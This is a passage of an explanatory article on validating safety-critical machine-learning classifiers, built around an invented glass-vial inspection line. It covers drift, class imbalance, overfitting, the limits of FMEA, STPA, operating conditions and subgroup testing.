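# Drift, class imbalance and overfitting in the validation of safety-critical machine learning

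## Learned models and how they are validated

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to example data rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Such a model might be used to find a tumour in a scan, a pedestrian on the road or a crack in a glass container. A system is safety-critical if a wrong answer can injure somebody, and its makers have to show that it is fit for its purpose before anyone relies on it. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software and machinery, using detailed standards. Learned models do not fit this practice well, partly because no written specification exists to check their behaviour against, and partly because some errors always remain. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's most important finding was that machine learning and safety engineering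 are far apart in their methods, standards and culture.

The example from here on is an invented production line. A drug maker fills 100,000 glass vials a day with an injectable medicine. Of these, 100 have a critical defect, one that could hurt a patient, such as a crack that lets bacteria in or a splinter of glass in the liquid. A camera photographs every vial, and a learned model uses the photograph to accept the vial for packing or reject it.

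### From labelled images to a decision

The vial model is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "defective" and "good". Its developers use supervised learning, in which people first collect examples and attach the correct answer, or label, to each one. On the vial line, experienced inspectors would label tens of thousands of images. The quality of these labels limits how good the model can be. If the inspectors overlook hairline cracks, the model learns to classify cracked vials as good, and a test using labels from the same inspectors will not reveal the error.

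The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern neural network for images has millions or billions of them. Before training, their values are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. During training, a program feeds in labelled images, compares each output with the label, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the right answer. With this loss, a defective vial with a score of 0.9 for "defective" adds about 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The program calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch of images, many thousands of times. No one specifies what a crack looks like, so the parameters come to encode whatever patterns in the pixels help lower the loss, whether or not an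 inspector would recognise them as signs of a defect.

The National Academies committee points out that the loss rarely reaches zero, and that zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about performance on new ones. The committee considers a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while engineers who follow established safety standards can build critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is so wide that the difference in units hardly matters.

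The trained model gives each vial a score between 0 and 1, which is higher for vials that resemble the defective examples. The engineers choose a threshold, and the system rejects every vial that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch a vial with a faint crack that scored 0.3. It would also reject more good vials, such as one with a harmless air bubble that scored 0.25. Changing the threshold changes these results while the model's parameters stay the same, so a claim about how well a classifier performs means little unless it includes the threshold.

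A score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of a defect only if the model is well calibrated, which means that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Training alone does not ensure this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains calibration in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* with the example of a cancer model. Among 100 patients to whom the model gives a 20 percent probability of breast cancer, about 20 should turn out to have it.

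A model might also flag a case as "undecided" when its confidence is very low, as the draft rule *Annex 22* suggests. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, released the draft, which covers artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing, for comment in July 2025. On the vial line, a human inspector would look at the undecided vials.

### One day on the line

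At the threshold that the engineers chose, the model caught 98 percent of the defective vials in its final test and wrongly rejected 1 percent of the good ones. If it does equally well in production, an average day comes out like this:

| | Model rejects the vial | Model passes the vial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vial is defective | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Vial is good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

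Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a model catches, here 98 percent, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes, here 99 percent. Both can be calculated from the four counts in the table, as can nearly everything else one may want to know about a classifier at a fixed threshold. But *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* (2021), a systematic review, found that very few studies reported the four counts, which it describes as the minimum. Most of the rejected vials are good, which matters a good deal when choosing pass marks.

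The table describes an average. If the model misses each defective vial independently with a probability of 2 percent, it misses none on about 13 percent of days and five or more on about 5 percent. The staff on the line would not notice the difference, because they can count the vials in the bin, but the missed ones go on to packing with nothing to distinguish them from nearly 99,000 good ones.

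Safety engineers would treat two missed vials a day as only one part of a measure of danger. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, takes its definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm usually means injury to people, though the National Academies committee also counts damage to property and the environment. On the vial line, the hazard is a defective vial that leaves the factory, and the harm is that the patient who receives the injection is infected or injured.

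To estimate the risk from the table, someone also has to estimate how often a nurse would spot the defect before the injection, how often the injection would cause harm, and how severe the harm would be. On a line that runs every day, two misses a day make 730 a year. If one in a hundred of them hurt a patient (another invented figure), about seven people a year would be harmed. Image data can't show whether seven is acceptable. The National Academies committee uses "tolerable risk" to mean the level of risk that society accepts in a given setting, and considers a system safe when its risk is below that level.

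Risk can also rise even if the model's performance doesn't change. If a bad delivery of glass doubles the defects to 200 a day, the misses also double, to four, at the same sensitivity. Discarding the 999 good vials costs money but carries no risk in this sense, unless the medicine runs short. It would count as a risk under the broader ISO definition that the IET also quotes, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so it helps to check which definition a company's quality manual uses. Engineers traditionally search for hazards with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail, but a learned model can do harm without any part failing.

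### Training data, tuning data and test data

How informative the 98 percent figure is depends on which images the developers used to obtain it. They normally divide their labelled images into separate sets, including the training data, which the program uses to fit the model's parameters. A model's results on the training data are a poor guide to its performance on new images, because a large enough network can nearly memorise the examples it was trained on.

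Developers also train several versions of a model, with different network sizes, lengths of training or other settings, and compare them on tuning data, which are images that none of the versions trained on. The results are more reliable than results on the training data, but choosing the version with the best score makes that score somewhat too optimistic. Suppose twenty versions would each catch 97 percent of defects in the long run, and the tuning set has 200 defective vials. A typical version would miss six of them. If the versions erred independently, the luckiest would miss about two, so the developers would pick it and believe that it catches 99 percent. Real versions tend to miss the same vials, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

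For this reason, developers keep test data out of both training and tuning, and use it to estimate how the final model performs. The FDA states in its glossary that test data for medical products should be independent of the training and tuning data. This independence is hard to maintain in practice, even when a procedure requires it.

A test result applies only to the parameter values that were tested. Developers freeze a static model's parameters before use, so the result continues to apply. An adaptive model keeps learning in production, so its parameters change to values that nobody has tested. PIC/S therefore restricted its draft to static models that always give the same output for the same input, and advised against using any others in critical manufacturing steps. The restriction may change. By February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments on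 the draft and was revising it. In the notice for a June 2026 workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA asked experts how the rules could accommodate adaptive models.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning texts usually call the data used to tune a model the "validation set", so "validating" a model means comparing versions of it during development. For a regulator, validation is much more demanding. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*, a report on the agency's 2025 proposals for medical devices, the FDA uses the word to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use.

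*Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020) examined 201 papers on models that diagnose from medical images. In 118 of them "validation" referred to tuning alone, in 74 to the final testing alone, and in 9 to both. A reader of the phrase "98 percent sensitivity on the validation set" therefore cannot tell whether the figure comes from an independent test or from the images the developers used to choose the model. In the second case, the figure is likely to overstate the model's performance.

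Regulators have also confused the two meanings of "validation". In the glossary of its draft, PIC/S calls the tuning data the "validation dataset", although the draft supplements an older annex on computerised systems that uses "validation" in the regulatory sense. The pharmaceutical engineers' society ISPE (2025) objected to this term and to "test data", since in drug manufacturing a "test" tends to mean a formal procedure with legal weight. The FDA states in its glossary that it will not typically use "validation" for tuning. The following sections adopt the FDA's clearer usage, so "validation" always means showing with documented evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, and never refers to a dataset.

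Validation in this sense covers much more than running the model on test images. Under the PIC/S draft, an expert in the manufacturing process first takes responsibility for a detailed description of the model's purpose and the inputs it will receive, including rare ones. Before testing begins, the manufacturer then sets the metrics and pass thresholds and approves a test plan. Staff document and justify every departure from the plan. Once the model is in operation, they keep it under change control and monitor its performance and inputs.

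### The assumption beneath every test result

A test measures how the model did on a set of existing images. Using the result to predict how it will do on next month's vials requires assuming that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Loosely, a distribution describes which inputs occur, how often each occurs, and which answers are correct for them.

It is easy to overlook that the overall detection rate depends on how often each kind of defect occurs. Suppose that two thirds of the defective vials in the test had cracks and one third had particles in the liquid, and that the model caught 99.5 percent of the cracks and 95 percent of the particles, which gives the 98 percent overall. Then the glass supplier improves, the filling needles start to shed metal, and the proportions swap. The model is as good at detecting each kind of defect as before, but it now catches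 only 96.5 percent overall, and the average number of misses rises from 2 to 3.5 a day. A larger test with the old proportions would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the old overall rate.

Inputs unlike any in the training data are a worse problem, because even the separate figures for cracks and particles are then no guide. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A client of his used a model to grade the seriousness of production incidents from their written descriptions. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Descriptions there lacked the words the model relied on, such as "sterile", so it graded every incident low or medium, including some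 that deserved a high grade. Staff approved each grade because it looked plausible, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. Bhandari gives no figures and does not name the client, so the case cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that people who check outputs one at a time can miss it.

Mathematicians have proved limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but the National Academies committee judges that the assumptions behind these proofs do not hold in practice. The committee also warns against trusting a learned model on inputs that its training data does not cover. It concedes that coverage is hard to define for images, because every image is far from every other when they are compared by raw pixels.

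A good test result can mislead even a careful team. Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed model meets, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Because of drift, a test result that was accurate on the day of the test may no longer describe how the model performs in use, even if no one has changed the model.

Class imbalance is a large difference in how often the classes occur. The dangerous class is usually the rare one, like the 100 defective vials among 100,000. A model's overall score can then look excellent because it does well on the harmless majority, even if it does badly on the dangerous cases.

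A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold for new data. For example, if a team photographs most of its defective vials on a day when the camera lens is smeared, the model can learn to treat the smear as a sign of a defect. New images taken with a clean lens would reveal the mistake, but the model passes if the test images come from that same day, because they have the same smear.

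## Why a list of failure modes is not enough

A model that suffers from drift, class imbalance or overfitting can pass cracked vials while the camera, the computer and the program all work as designed. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss this because it looks for hazards part by part. The National Academies committee counts FMEA among the basic tools of safety engineering, and a careful team would certainly do one for the vial line. It would cover the lamp and the conveyor in detail but leave gaps in the row for the model, where detail matters most.

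### How engineers build an FMEA

A team with members from several departments states the function of each part. The team then lists the part's failure modes, which are the ways it could fail to perform that function, and records a cause and an effect for each. It also gives each failure mode three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how well existing checks would catch it in time. The detection scale is reversed, so a 10 means that the checks would almost certainly miss the failure.

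*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes how the team multiplies the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number, and deals with the highest numbers first. Multiplying can hide a serious danger, because a failure rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 54, the same as one rated 3, 6 and 3, even though the 9 may stand for a death. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for European space projects, avoids this by using severity alone. It advises designers to consider safeguards for any failure in the two worst classes, which include loss of life and loss of the mission.

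Here are two rows, one for the lamp that lights the vials and one for the model, shown as columns. The ratings are invented.

| | Lamp | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Light each vial at or above a set brightness | Reject vials with a critical defect and pass the rest |
| Failure mode | Brightness falls below the limit | Passes a cracked vial |
| Cause | The LEDs age | ? |
| Effect | Cracks do not show in the dark images, and a patient may be harmed | A patient may be harmed |
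| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 | ? |
| Detection | 2 | 10 |
| Risk priority number | 54 | ? |

The lamp is easy to rate because its occurrence rating comes from the manufacturer's figures for LED life and the factory's maintenance log. Its detection rating is low because a light sensor stops the line when the brightness drops. If the team considers a score of 54 too high, it can replace the lamps more often.

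The team can fill in the severity for the model, because a cracked vial is equally dangerous however it got through. The detection rating is 10 because a missed vial looks like all the others in the box. The cause is harder to fill in, because "the score was below the threshold" only restates the failure, and the score comes from millions of parameters, none of which is faulty on its own. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers can hardly establish a causal link between a network's input and its output, and that this also hinders other standard methods, such as fault tree analysis.

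The team might base the occurrence rating on the test result. If two thirds of the 100 daily defects are cracks and the model misses 0.5 percent of them, as in the earlier example, one cracked vial gets through about every three days. But that figure holds only if production has the same kinds of crack as the test, in the same proportions. If the team cannot agree on an occurrence rating, which runs from 1 to 10, the risk priority number could be anywhere from 90 to 900.

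### Why the gaps are hard to fill

A failure is a departure from a specified function, so someone must first specify the function. One number is enough for the lamp, but no one can turn "reject vials with a critical defect" into a rule about pixels that separates every crack from every scratch. The National Academies committee regards the training examples as the real specification of a learned component, one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on assuming that an image between two known images should get an answer between their labels. It is unclear what that answer should be when one known image shows a harmless scratch and the other shows a crack.

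The team can still recognise a failure afterwards, since an inspector with a microscope can establish that a particular vial was cracked. But the team can't work out the failures in advance by going through a specification line by line and asking how the part could violate each one.

The gap in the occurrence row has more to do with how models fail. Many hardware parts fail at random. Identical lamps in identical conditions burn out at different times, but a test can measure their average failure rate. Software failures are systematic. They follow from the design whenever the right conditions arise, and only a change to the design removes them. The vial model is static, so if it gives an image of a faint crack a score of 0.3, it will give that image the same score every time.

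This makes duplication much less useful. Suppose two lamps each have a one in a thousand chance of failing during a shift. If they fail independently, both will fail in about one shift in a million. But two copies of the vial model would miss exactly the same images, so the extra copy would add nothing. Different models trained on similar images may also share weaknesses, and ECSS recommends against relying on one learned model to compensate for another.

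Systematic failures can still have a frequency, because the vials arrive in an unpredictable mix and the model misses some share of them. That share depends on the vials as well as the model. An FMEA has only one cell for it, even though a new glass supplier can suddenly change it.

A technician can also measure how a worn lamp differs physically from a new one. The model has the same parameters whether it misses a crack or catches one, and only the image differs. It fails on certain kinds of image, such as those showing hairline cracks in the neck of the vial, where the lamp's reflection falls. The team could try to list these kinds by combining factors, but five crack positions, four widths, three fill levels, four brightness levels and five batches of glass already make 1,200 combinations.

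The regions also don't have to follow factors that a person would think of. Willers and colleagues point out that people analyse a scene by what is in it, while a network works with pixel values, so engineers can hardly identify the network's critical cases beforehand. The National Academies committee mentions a model for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. "Bear on grass" would have been an important row in the model's FMEA, but no one would have thought to add it just from knowing the model's purpose.

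Even a correct row can cover several different problems. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains that very different conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies. The vial model might miss a crack because such cracks were rare in its training data, in which case more images of them would help, or because the lens is dirty and needs cleaning.

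### Harm with nothing broken

A detector can overlook an object even when nothing has malfunctioned. Vehicle engineers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from the limitations of a system that has no fault. ISO 26262, their main standard for the safety of electronics, does not cover such cases.

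Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch describe how harm arises under this standard. A functional insufficiency is a weakness already in the model, such as poor performance on signs missing from its training data. A triggering condition, such as a new design of stop sign, exposes the weakness. The model then gives a wrong output, and the car may drive through the junction without stopping. The wrong output may also be harmless. If the model mistakes the new sign for another one that requires stopping, the car still stops.

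ISO 21448 distinguishes between known and unknown scenarios, and requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from the unknown ones is acceptable. It also requires them to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. An FMEA cannot show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, because nobody can write a row for a scenario they don't know about. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and calls for analyses of how developers build a model. Schmitt and colleagues complain that these standards do not specify which techniques to use. Neither standard applies to a drug factory, but the chain from a hidden weakness to a harmful output is the same there.

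A team can find some harms only by looking beyond the model. Suppose an inspector re-examines the 1,097 rejected vials each day to save the good ones. There are about ten good vials for every defective one, and the inspector gets used to releasing vials. If the inspector mistakenly releases 5 percent of the defective vials in the reject bin, that is about five a day, more than twice as many as the model misses. An FMEA of the model would not include this error, because the model rejected those vials correctly.

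The severity of an error can also depend on the wider system. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. This error almost certainly makes no difference to safety, but common metrics count it the same as missing a person directly in front of the car.

### How far the criticism goes

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (March 2023) concludes that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is unsuitable for systems of this kind. She argues that FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where people know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails. FMEA targets defects in components, so it misses failures that emerge from interactions between them.

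Because software has no random failure rates to measure, engineers decide how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and use stricter development techniques when the required reduction is greater. Most importantly, Khlaaf argues that this approach does not work for learned models either. It relies on the design determining the behaviour, but a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Strict coding rules for the vial model's training program would prevent some bugs, but they would not determine whether the model finds cracks in the neck. Khlaaf therefore wants engineers to examine where the data came from, analyse the whole system, and state the conditions in which it may operate.

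Khlaaf's argument about occurrence rates is strong, but rejecting FMEA goes too far. Khlaaf calls learned models non-deterministic, although a static classifier like the one on the vial line is deterministic. Engineers also use FMEA for manufacturing processes, where many failures, such as a wrong machine setting, are systematic. The proposed replacement is itself a table of hazards, with triggers, effects and a risk index that combines severity and probability. One sample row concerns a skin cancer classifier used on skin tones that its training data did not properly represent. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" and "probable" but gives no data for the probability. The paper leaves how to determine likelihoods to future work, so the new table has the same problem with occurrence rates as FMEA.

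The National Academies committee is more cautious. It expects developers to start with existing risk management techniques but says these may not be fully sufficient. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, collecting training data for each, and verifying the error rate in each, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm. On the vial line, cracks in the neck would then have their own measured miss rate. This would prevent a model from doing better on common cases by doing worse on rare ones, a trade-off the committee sees as a basic shortcoming of current methods.

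The committee wants the scenarios to be exhaustive, but it also says that many systems will encounter things that are new to them even within their intended conditions. It therefore asks for a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the model to handle. Building one is difficult because developers who collect examples of novel inputs will usually want to train the model on them, and the inputs are then no longer novel. The committee concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether the novel inputs in a test are representative of future ones.

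### Better places to use a list

The ML FMEA of Schmitt and colleagues avoids much of this trouble by analysing the development process instead of the finished model. The team, most of whom work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data to studying feedback from use, and lists failure modes and remedies for each. For example, developers may collect too few rare cases, which they can remedy by deliberately seeking them out. When they test the model, they may use data derived from the training data and so overestimate the model's reliability, and the remedy is to collect an independent test set.

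A process has a specification, so an auditor can check whether people followed it. On the vial line, the auditor could check whether the team collected separate test images, and count how often a second inspector finds a wrong label. Both the cause and the occurrence rating would then be based on evidence.

Some of the proposed remedies fit their failure modes poorly. For incorrectly scaled data, for example, Schmitt and colleagues suggest automating the creation of input features, which would not necessarily correct the scaling. They have not yet published a worked case and describe the method as "not designed to be a stand-alone tool". A team could also complete all eleven steps properly and still have a model that misses cracks in the neck.

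ECSS, by contrast, treats the model as the smallest unit of software and assumes that nothing in training, which the ML FMEA examines, is relevant to safety. Its failure modes concern the model's function and the data going in and out. The model may not perform its function, or may perform it wrongly or at the wrong time. There may be too much or too little data, a value may be incorrect or outside its permitted range, or the data may have the wrong type.

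These modes would be useful on the vial line. If the model's decision arrives a fraction of a second late, the machine may remove the next vial and let the defective one pass. The team can list this failure without knowing anything about neural networks, and a timer can detect it. But every cracked vial the model misjudges falls under one mode, "function performed wrongly".

Still, that line can be enough to justify a safeguard. ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a model to estimate its distance from the surface. The lander wastes fuel if its boosters fire too early and crashes if they fire too late. Engineers can add another distance sensor, run a conventional algorithm alongside the model, check whether the incoming data resemble the training data, and use a fixed rule to choose which estimate to trust. ECSS calls this arrangement a safety cage, and it protects against wrong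 estimates whatever their cause.

A drug maker could similarly add an electrical leak test, which finds cracks without a camera. If it caught 90 percent of the cracked vials that the model misses, one cracked vial would get through about every thirty days instead of every three. The 90 percent would have to be measured on vials that the model had missed, because very fine cracks may be difficult for both methods. The test would not detect glass splinters in the liquid.

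Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply FMEA to the running system. Their AI-FMEA table has twelve failure modes at four levels, from technical components to networks of models and their governance. Most of the twelve concern language models and programs that act on their own, but drift, sensitivity to small changes in the input and overconfidence also apply to the vial line. The table lists typical causes, signals and controls for each mode. For drift, one signal is a growing number of errors on a fixed set of reference cases. The table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so it cannot show which problem to tackle first. But a signal an engineer can monitor is arguably more useful than a detection rating that a committee has guessed.

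System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe its four steps, which would go roughly like this on the vial line:

1. The team names the losses that it wants to prevent, such as an injured patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a defective vial leaving the factory. It turns each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
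2. It draws the control structure. This includes the model, the machine that removes rejected vials, the inspector and the engineer who sets the threshold, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them.
3. For every control action, it asks whether harm could follow if the action were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short.
4. It looks for reasons why this might happen, and changes the controls.

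The third step would identify the inspector who releases defective vials from the reject bin, and the fourth would identify the ten good vials for every bad one. STPA is therefore better than a component FMEA at finding failures that involve people and several parts of a system, but it takes a lot of time and expertise. To reduce this effort, Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The language model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They designed controls for only three of the hazards. They also did not compare the list with an expert's analysis or with real incidents, so the study does not show that the list, though long, is complete.

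### Completeness and occurrence rates

The National Academies committee suggests that several teams draw up requirements independently, and takes good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. A similar comparison can give a rough estimate of how many failure modes the teams have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 failure modes and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 40. If it has also found half of all failure modes, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing.

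Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate comes out too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely with a learned model. Two teams of experienced engineers could both overlook the snow behind the bears, for example. Incidents in use will reveal some of the missing failures, but only after they have happened. The committee wants an independent body to investigate the causes of these incidents and have manufacturers correct them.

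Occurrence rates also become easier to estimate once a system is in use, but only if someone records how much it was used. Pan and colleagues show this using 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They divided each month's count by the miles driven that month. For Waymo, one of the four companies, the rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points under the usual assumption that events are independent. But the counts varied about twice as much as they would if events were independent. With the standard error corrected to 1.6 points, the fall was no longer distinguishable from zero.

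The vial line has no number equivalent to miles. To calculate how often the model misses cracks, the factory needs to know how many cracked vials passed the camera, but it knows only about the ones the model caught. It could look for the others among the accepted vials, but on an average day only about one in 49,000 of those is defective.

So the team should complete the model's row as far as it can. The severity and detection ratings are good reason to run a leak test, and an FMEA of the process may reveal that nobody checked the labels. If the team guesses the occurrence rating, it should not treat the resulting risk priority number as a measurement. Nor should it assume that the list covers every danger.

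### Risk categories with a measurable sign

The team can also look for classes of causes without predicting each failure. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that the failure modes in their eleven steps fell into three groups: problems with data, limitations of the model, and difficulties in deployment. Drift, class imbalance and overfitting are narrower categories, and each has a sign that engineers can measure. If a model does much better on its training images than on new ones, it has probably overfitted, even if nobody knows which detail it has learned.

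These three categories leave out several important causes. Willers and colleagues list nine "safety concerns" for learned models that interpret camera images and other sensor data in vehicles. Some overlap with these categories, but others, such as wrong labels and deliberate attack, are separate. The table applies both kinds to the vial line.

| Category | Example | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
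| Drift | A new supplier's glass looks different | Recent images or scores differ from those in the test |
| Class imbalance | The model has seen few defective vials | Sensitivity is low although overall accuracy is high |
| Overfitting | The model relies on a smear on the lens | Results are worse on new images than on training images |
| Wrong labels | Inspectors overlooked hairline cracks | Other inspectors disagree with the labels |
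| Brittleness and attack | A tiny change to an image hides a crack | Sensitivity falls on deliberately altered images |
| Unreliable confidence | A cracked vial gets a score of 0.01 | Stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies |
| Metrics that ignore harm | A missed crack counts the same as a wasted good vial | The ranking of models changes when errors are weighted by harm |

Wrong labels are especially awkward because they can distort the signs for the other categories, such as the measured sensitivity.

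In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Willers and colleagues worry most about changes to a car's surroundings, such as stickers, because an attacker can make them without breaking into the car's computer. The National Academies committee reports that on RobustBench, a well-known test of resistance to deliberate attacks, the best models have not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy. On a vial line, an attacker would probably need access to the factory or its network, so ordinary security measures offer more protection there than on a public road.

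Willers and colleagues also list opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a network reaches its answers. Opacity has no simple measurable sign and makes all the other problems harder to find. Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and grouped them by whether they come from the open world, the data, the network or its evaluation.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) proposes arguing that a system is safe by demonstrating that such concerns are absent, and illustrates the method with a driverless regional train. The demonstration covers only the concerns on the list, and the list's growth from nine to fourteen suggests that it is also incomplete. But a team needs less foresight to identify a category of concern than a specific failure mode. A check for changes in the images can raise an alarm about a new supplier's glass even if no one on the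 team had thought that glass could cause a problem.

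## Describing the operating conditions and their subgroups

To judge whether a new supplier's glass matters, the team on the vial line needs a record of which glass the model was meant for. The type of glass is one of the model's operating conditions, the stated range of inputs and circumstances in which people may use it. In driving, engineers call this range the operational design domain. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes the definition from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It covers the conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, such as weather, place and time of day, and any features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. The absences are easy to forget, but a motorway system may rely on the absence of pedestrians, and the vial model may rely on the absence of printing on the glass.

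The wording of the declared domain can have regulatory consequences. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) is a proposal for draft United Nations guidance on automated driving. Under the proposal, whether poor performance is an unreasonable risk would depend on how often it occurs and how severe it is within the declared domain. A company could then make a weak system look acceptable by declaring a narrow domain, so it would also have to show that the system stays inside that domain.

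### Writing the description

The team starts by listing the variables that change either the picture or the correct answer. No single department knows them all. The maintenance staff know how the lamps age, and the buyers may be the only people who know that one supplier's glass is slightly green. The team then gives each variable a range and divides the range into subgroups, parts of the operating conditions that it will test and report separately. For the vial line, the result might look like this:

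| Variable | Stated range | Subgroups | How the factory notices a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 70 to 110 percent of normal brightness | 5: normal, slightly dim, near the lower limit, uneven, with stray daylight | A light sensor stops the line |
| Container size | 2, 5, 10 and 20 ml | 4 | The machine setting changes |
| Critical defect | All known types | 8, such as a crack in the neck, a glass splinter or a badly seated stopper | It may not notice |
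| Glass supplier | A, B and C | 3 | Delivery records name the supplier |

The factory can enforce three of these ranges. It can't stop a ninth type of defect from reaching the camera, because the model is used to find the defects. The description covers only the defect types the team knows about so far.

Rare inputs need deliberate attention. Suppose cold vials mist over for the first half hour after the annual shutdown. On a line that runs around the clock, about 2,000 vials would pass in that time, two of them defective on average. A sample taken on ordinary days would contain no misted vials, so someone who has worked through a restart has to mention the misting.

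The team also writes down known limits, such as the camera being unable to see glass hidden by the metal cap, and faulty inputs, such as blurred pictures. Finally, an expert in the process approves the description before the acceptance test, so that a team that sees poor results for supplier C cannot remove C from the description and report a pass. Excluding C is legitimate if the factory then stops buying C's glass or inspects those vials by hand.

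The incident-grading model described earlier was trained at a drug company's sterile site and then also used at a packaging site, because nothing in its original description limited it to the sterile site. According to Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a site it was not trained on. If the original description had included that limit, someone would have had to decide openly to use the model at the packaging site, though the model would not have graded packaging incidents any better.

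### From four variables to 480 combinations

Subgroups are necessary because a model can perform well on average but badly in one of them. Suppose that a tenth of the defective vials come from supplier C, and that the model catches 85 percent of these and 99.4 percent of the others. Its overall sensitivity is still 98 percent, although supplier C accounts for 1.5 of the two defective vials it misses on an average day.

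Testing each variable separately can hide problems in the same way, since the model may perform well in dim light and on neck cracks but not on neck cracks in dim light. Testing every combination would reveal this, but there are 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 480 combinations for defective vials alone. Good vials have no defect type, so they add 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, and more if the team separates those with harmless bubbles or scratches. The team can leave out impossible combinations. If supplier C makes only the two largest sizes, for example, the 480 combinations for defective vials drop to 400.

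The line produces 100 defective vials a day, so each of the 480 combinations would turn up about once every five days if all were equally common, and most are not. Collecting 50 of each would take 24,000 defective vials, the line's entire output of defects for eight months. (How many vials a subgroup really needs depends on the pass mark and is a matter for the next section.)

Each vial counts towards several subgroups. A set of 400 defective vials spread evenly over the combinations gives 50 for each defect type, 80 for each lighting state, 100 for each size and about 133 for each supplier. But it gives only 10 for each pairing of a defect type with a lighting state, and fewer than one for each full combination. An even spread also has a higher share of rare defects than production does, so the team has to weight the results by the production proportions before it quotes an overall rate.

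### Choosing what to test

One way to choose is by severity. All eight defects are critical, but a glass splinter that enters a vein may do more harm than a loose cap, which a nurse might notice. The team could test the three worst defects in every combination of lighting, size and supplier, which makes 180, and test the other five in fewer. This focuses testing on the defects that would do the most harm if missed, but doesn't help the team find out where misses are likely.

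Pairwise coverage reduces the number differently. The team chooses combinations so that every value of each variable appears at least once with every value of each other variable. The four variables have 143 such pairs, and 40 combinations are enough to include them all:

1. Number the defect types from 0 to 7 and the lighting states from 0 to 4, and list all 40 pairings of the two.
2. For each pairing, add the two numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the container size.
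3. The remainder after dividing the same sum by 3 gives the supplier.

At least 40 combinations are needed, because each pairing of a defect with a lighting state needs its own. With 50 vials in each combination, the test requires 2,000 defective vials instead of 24,000.

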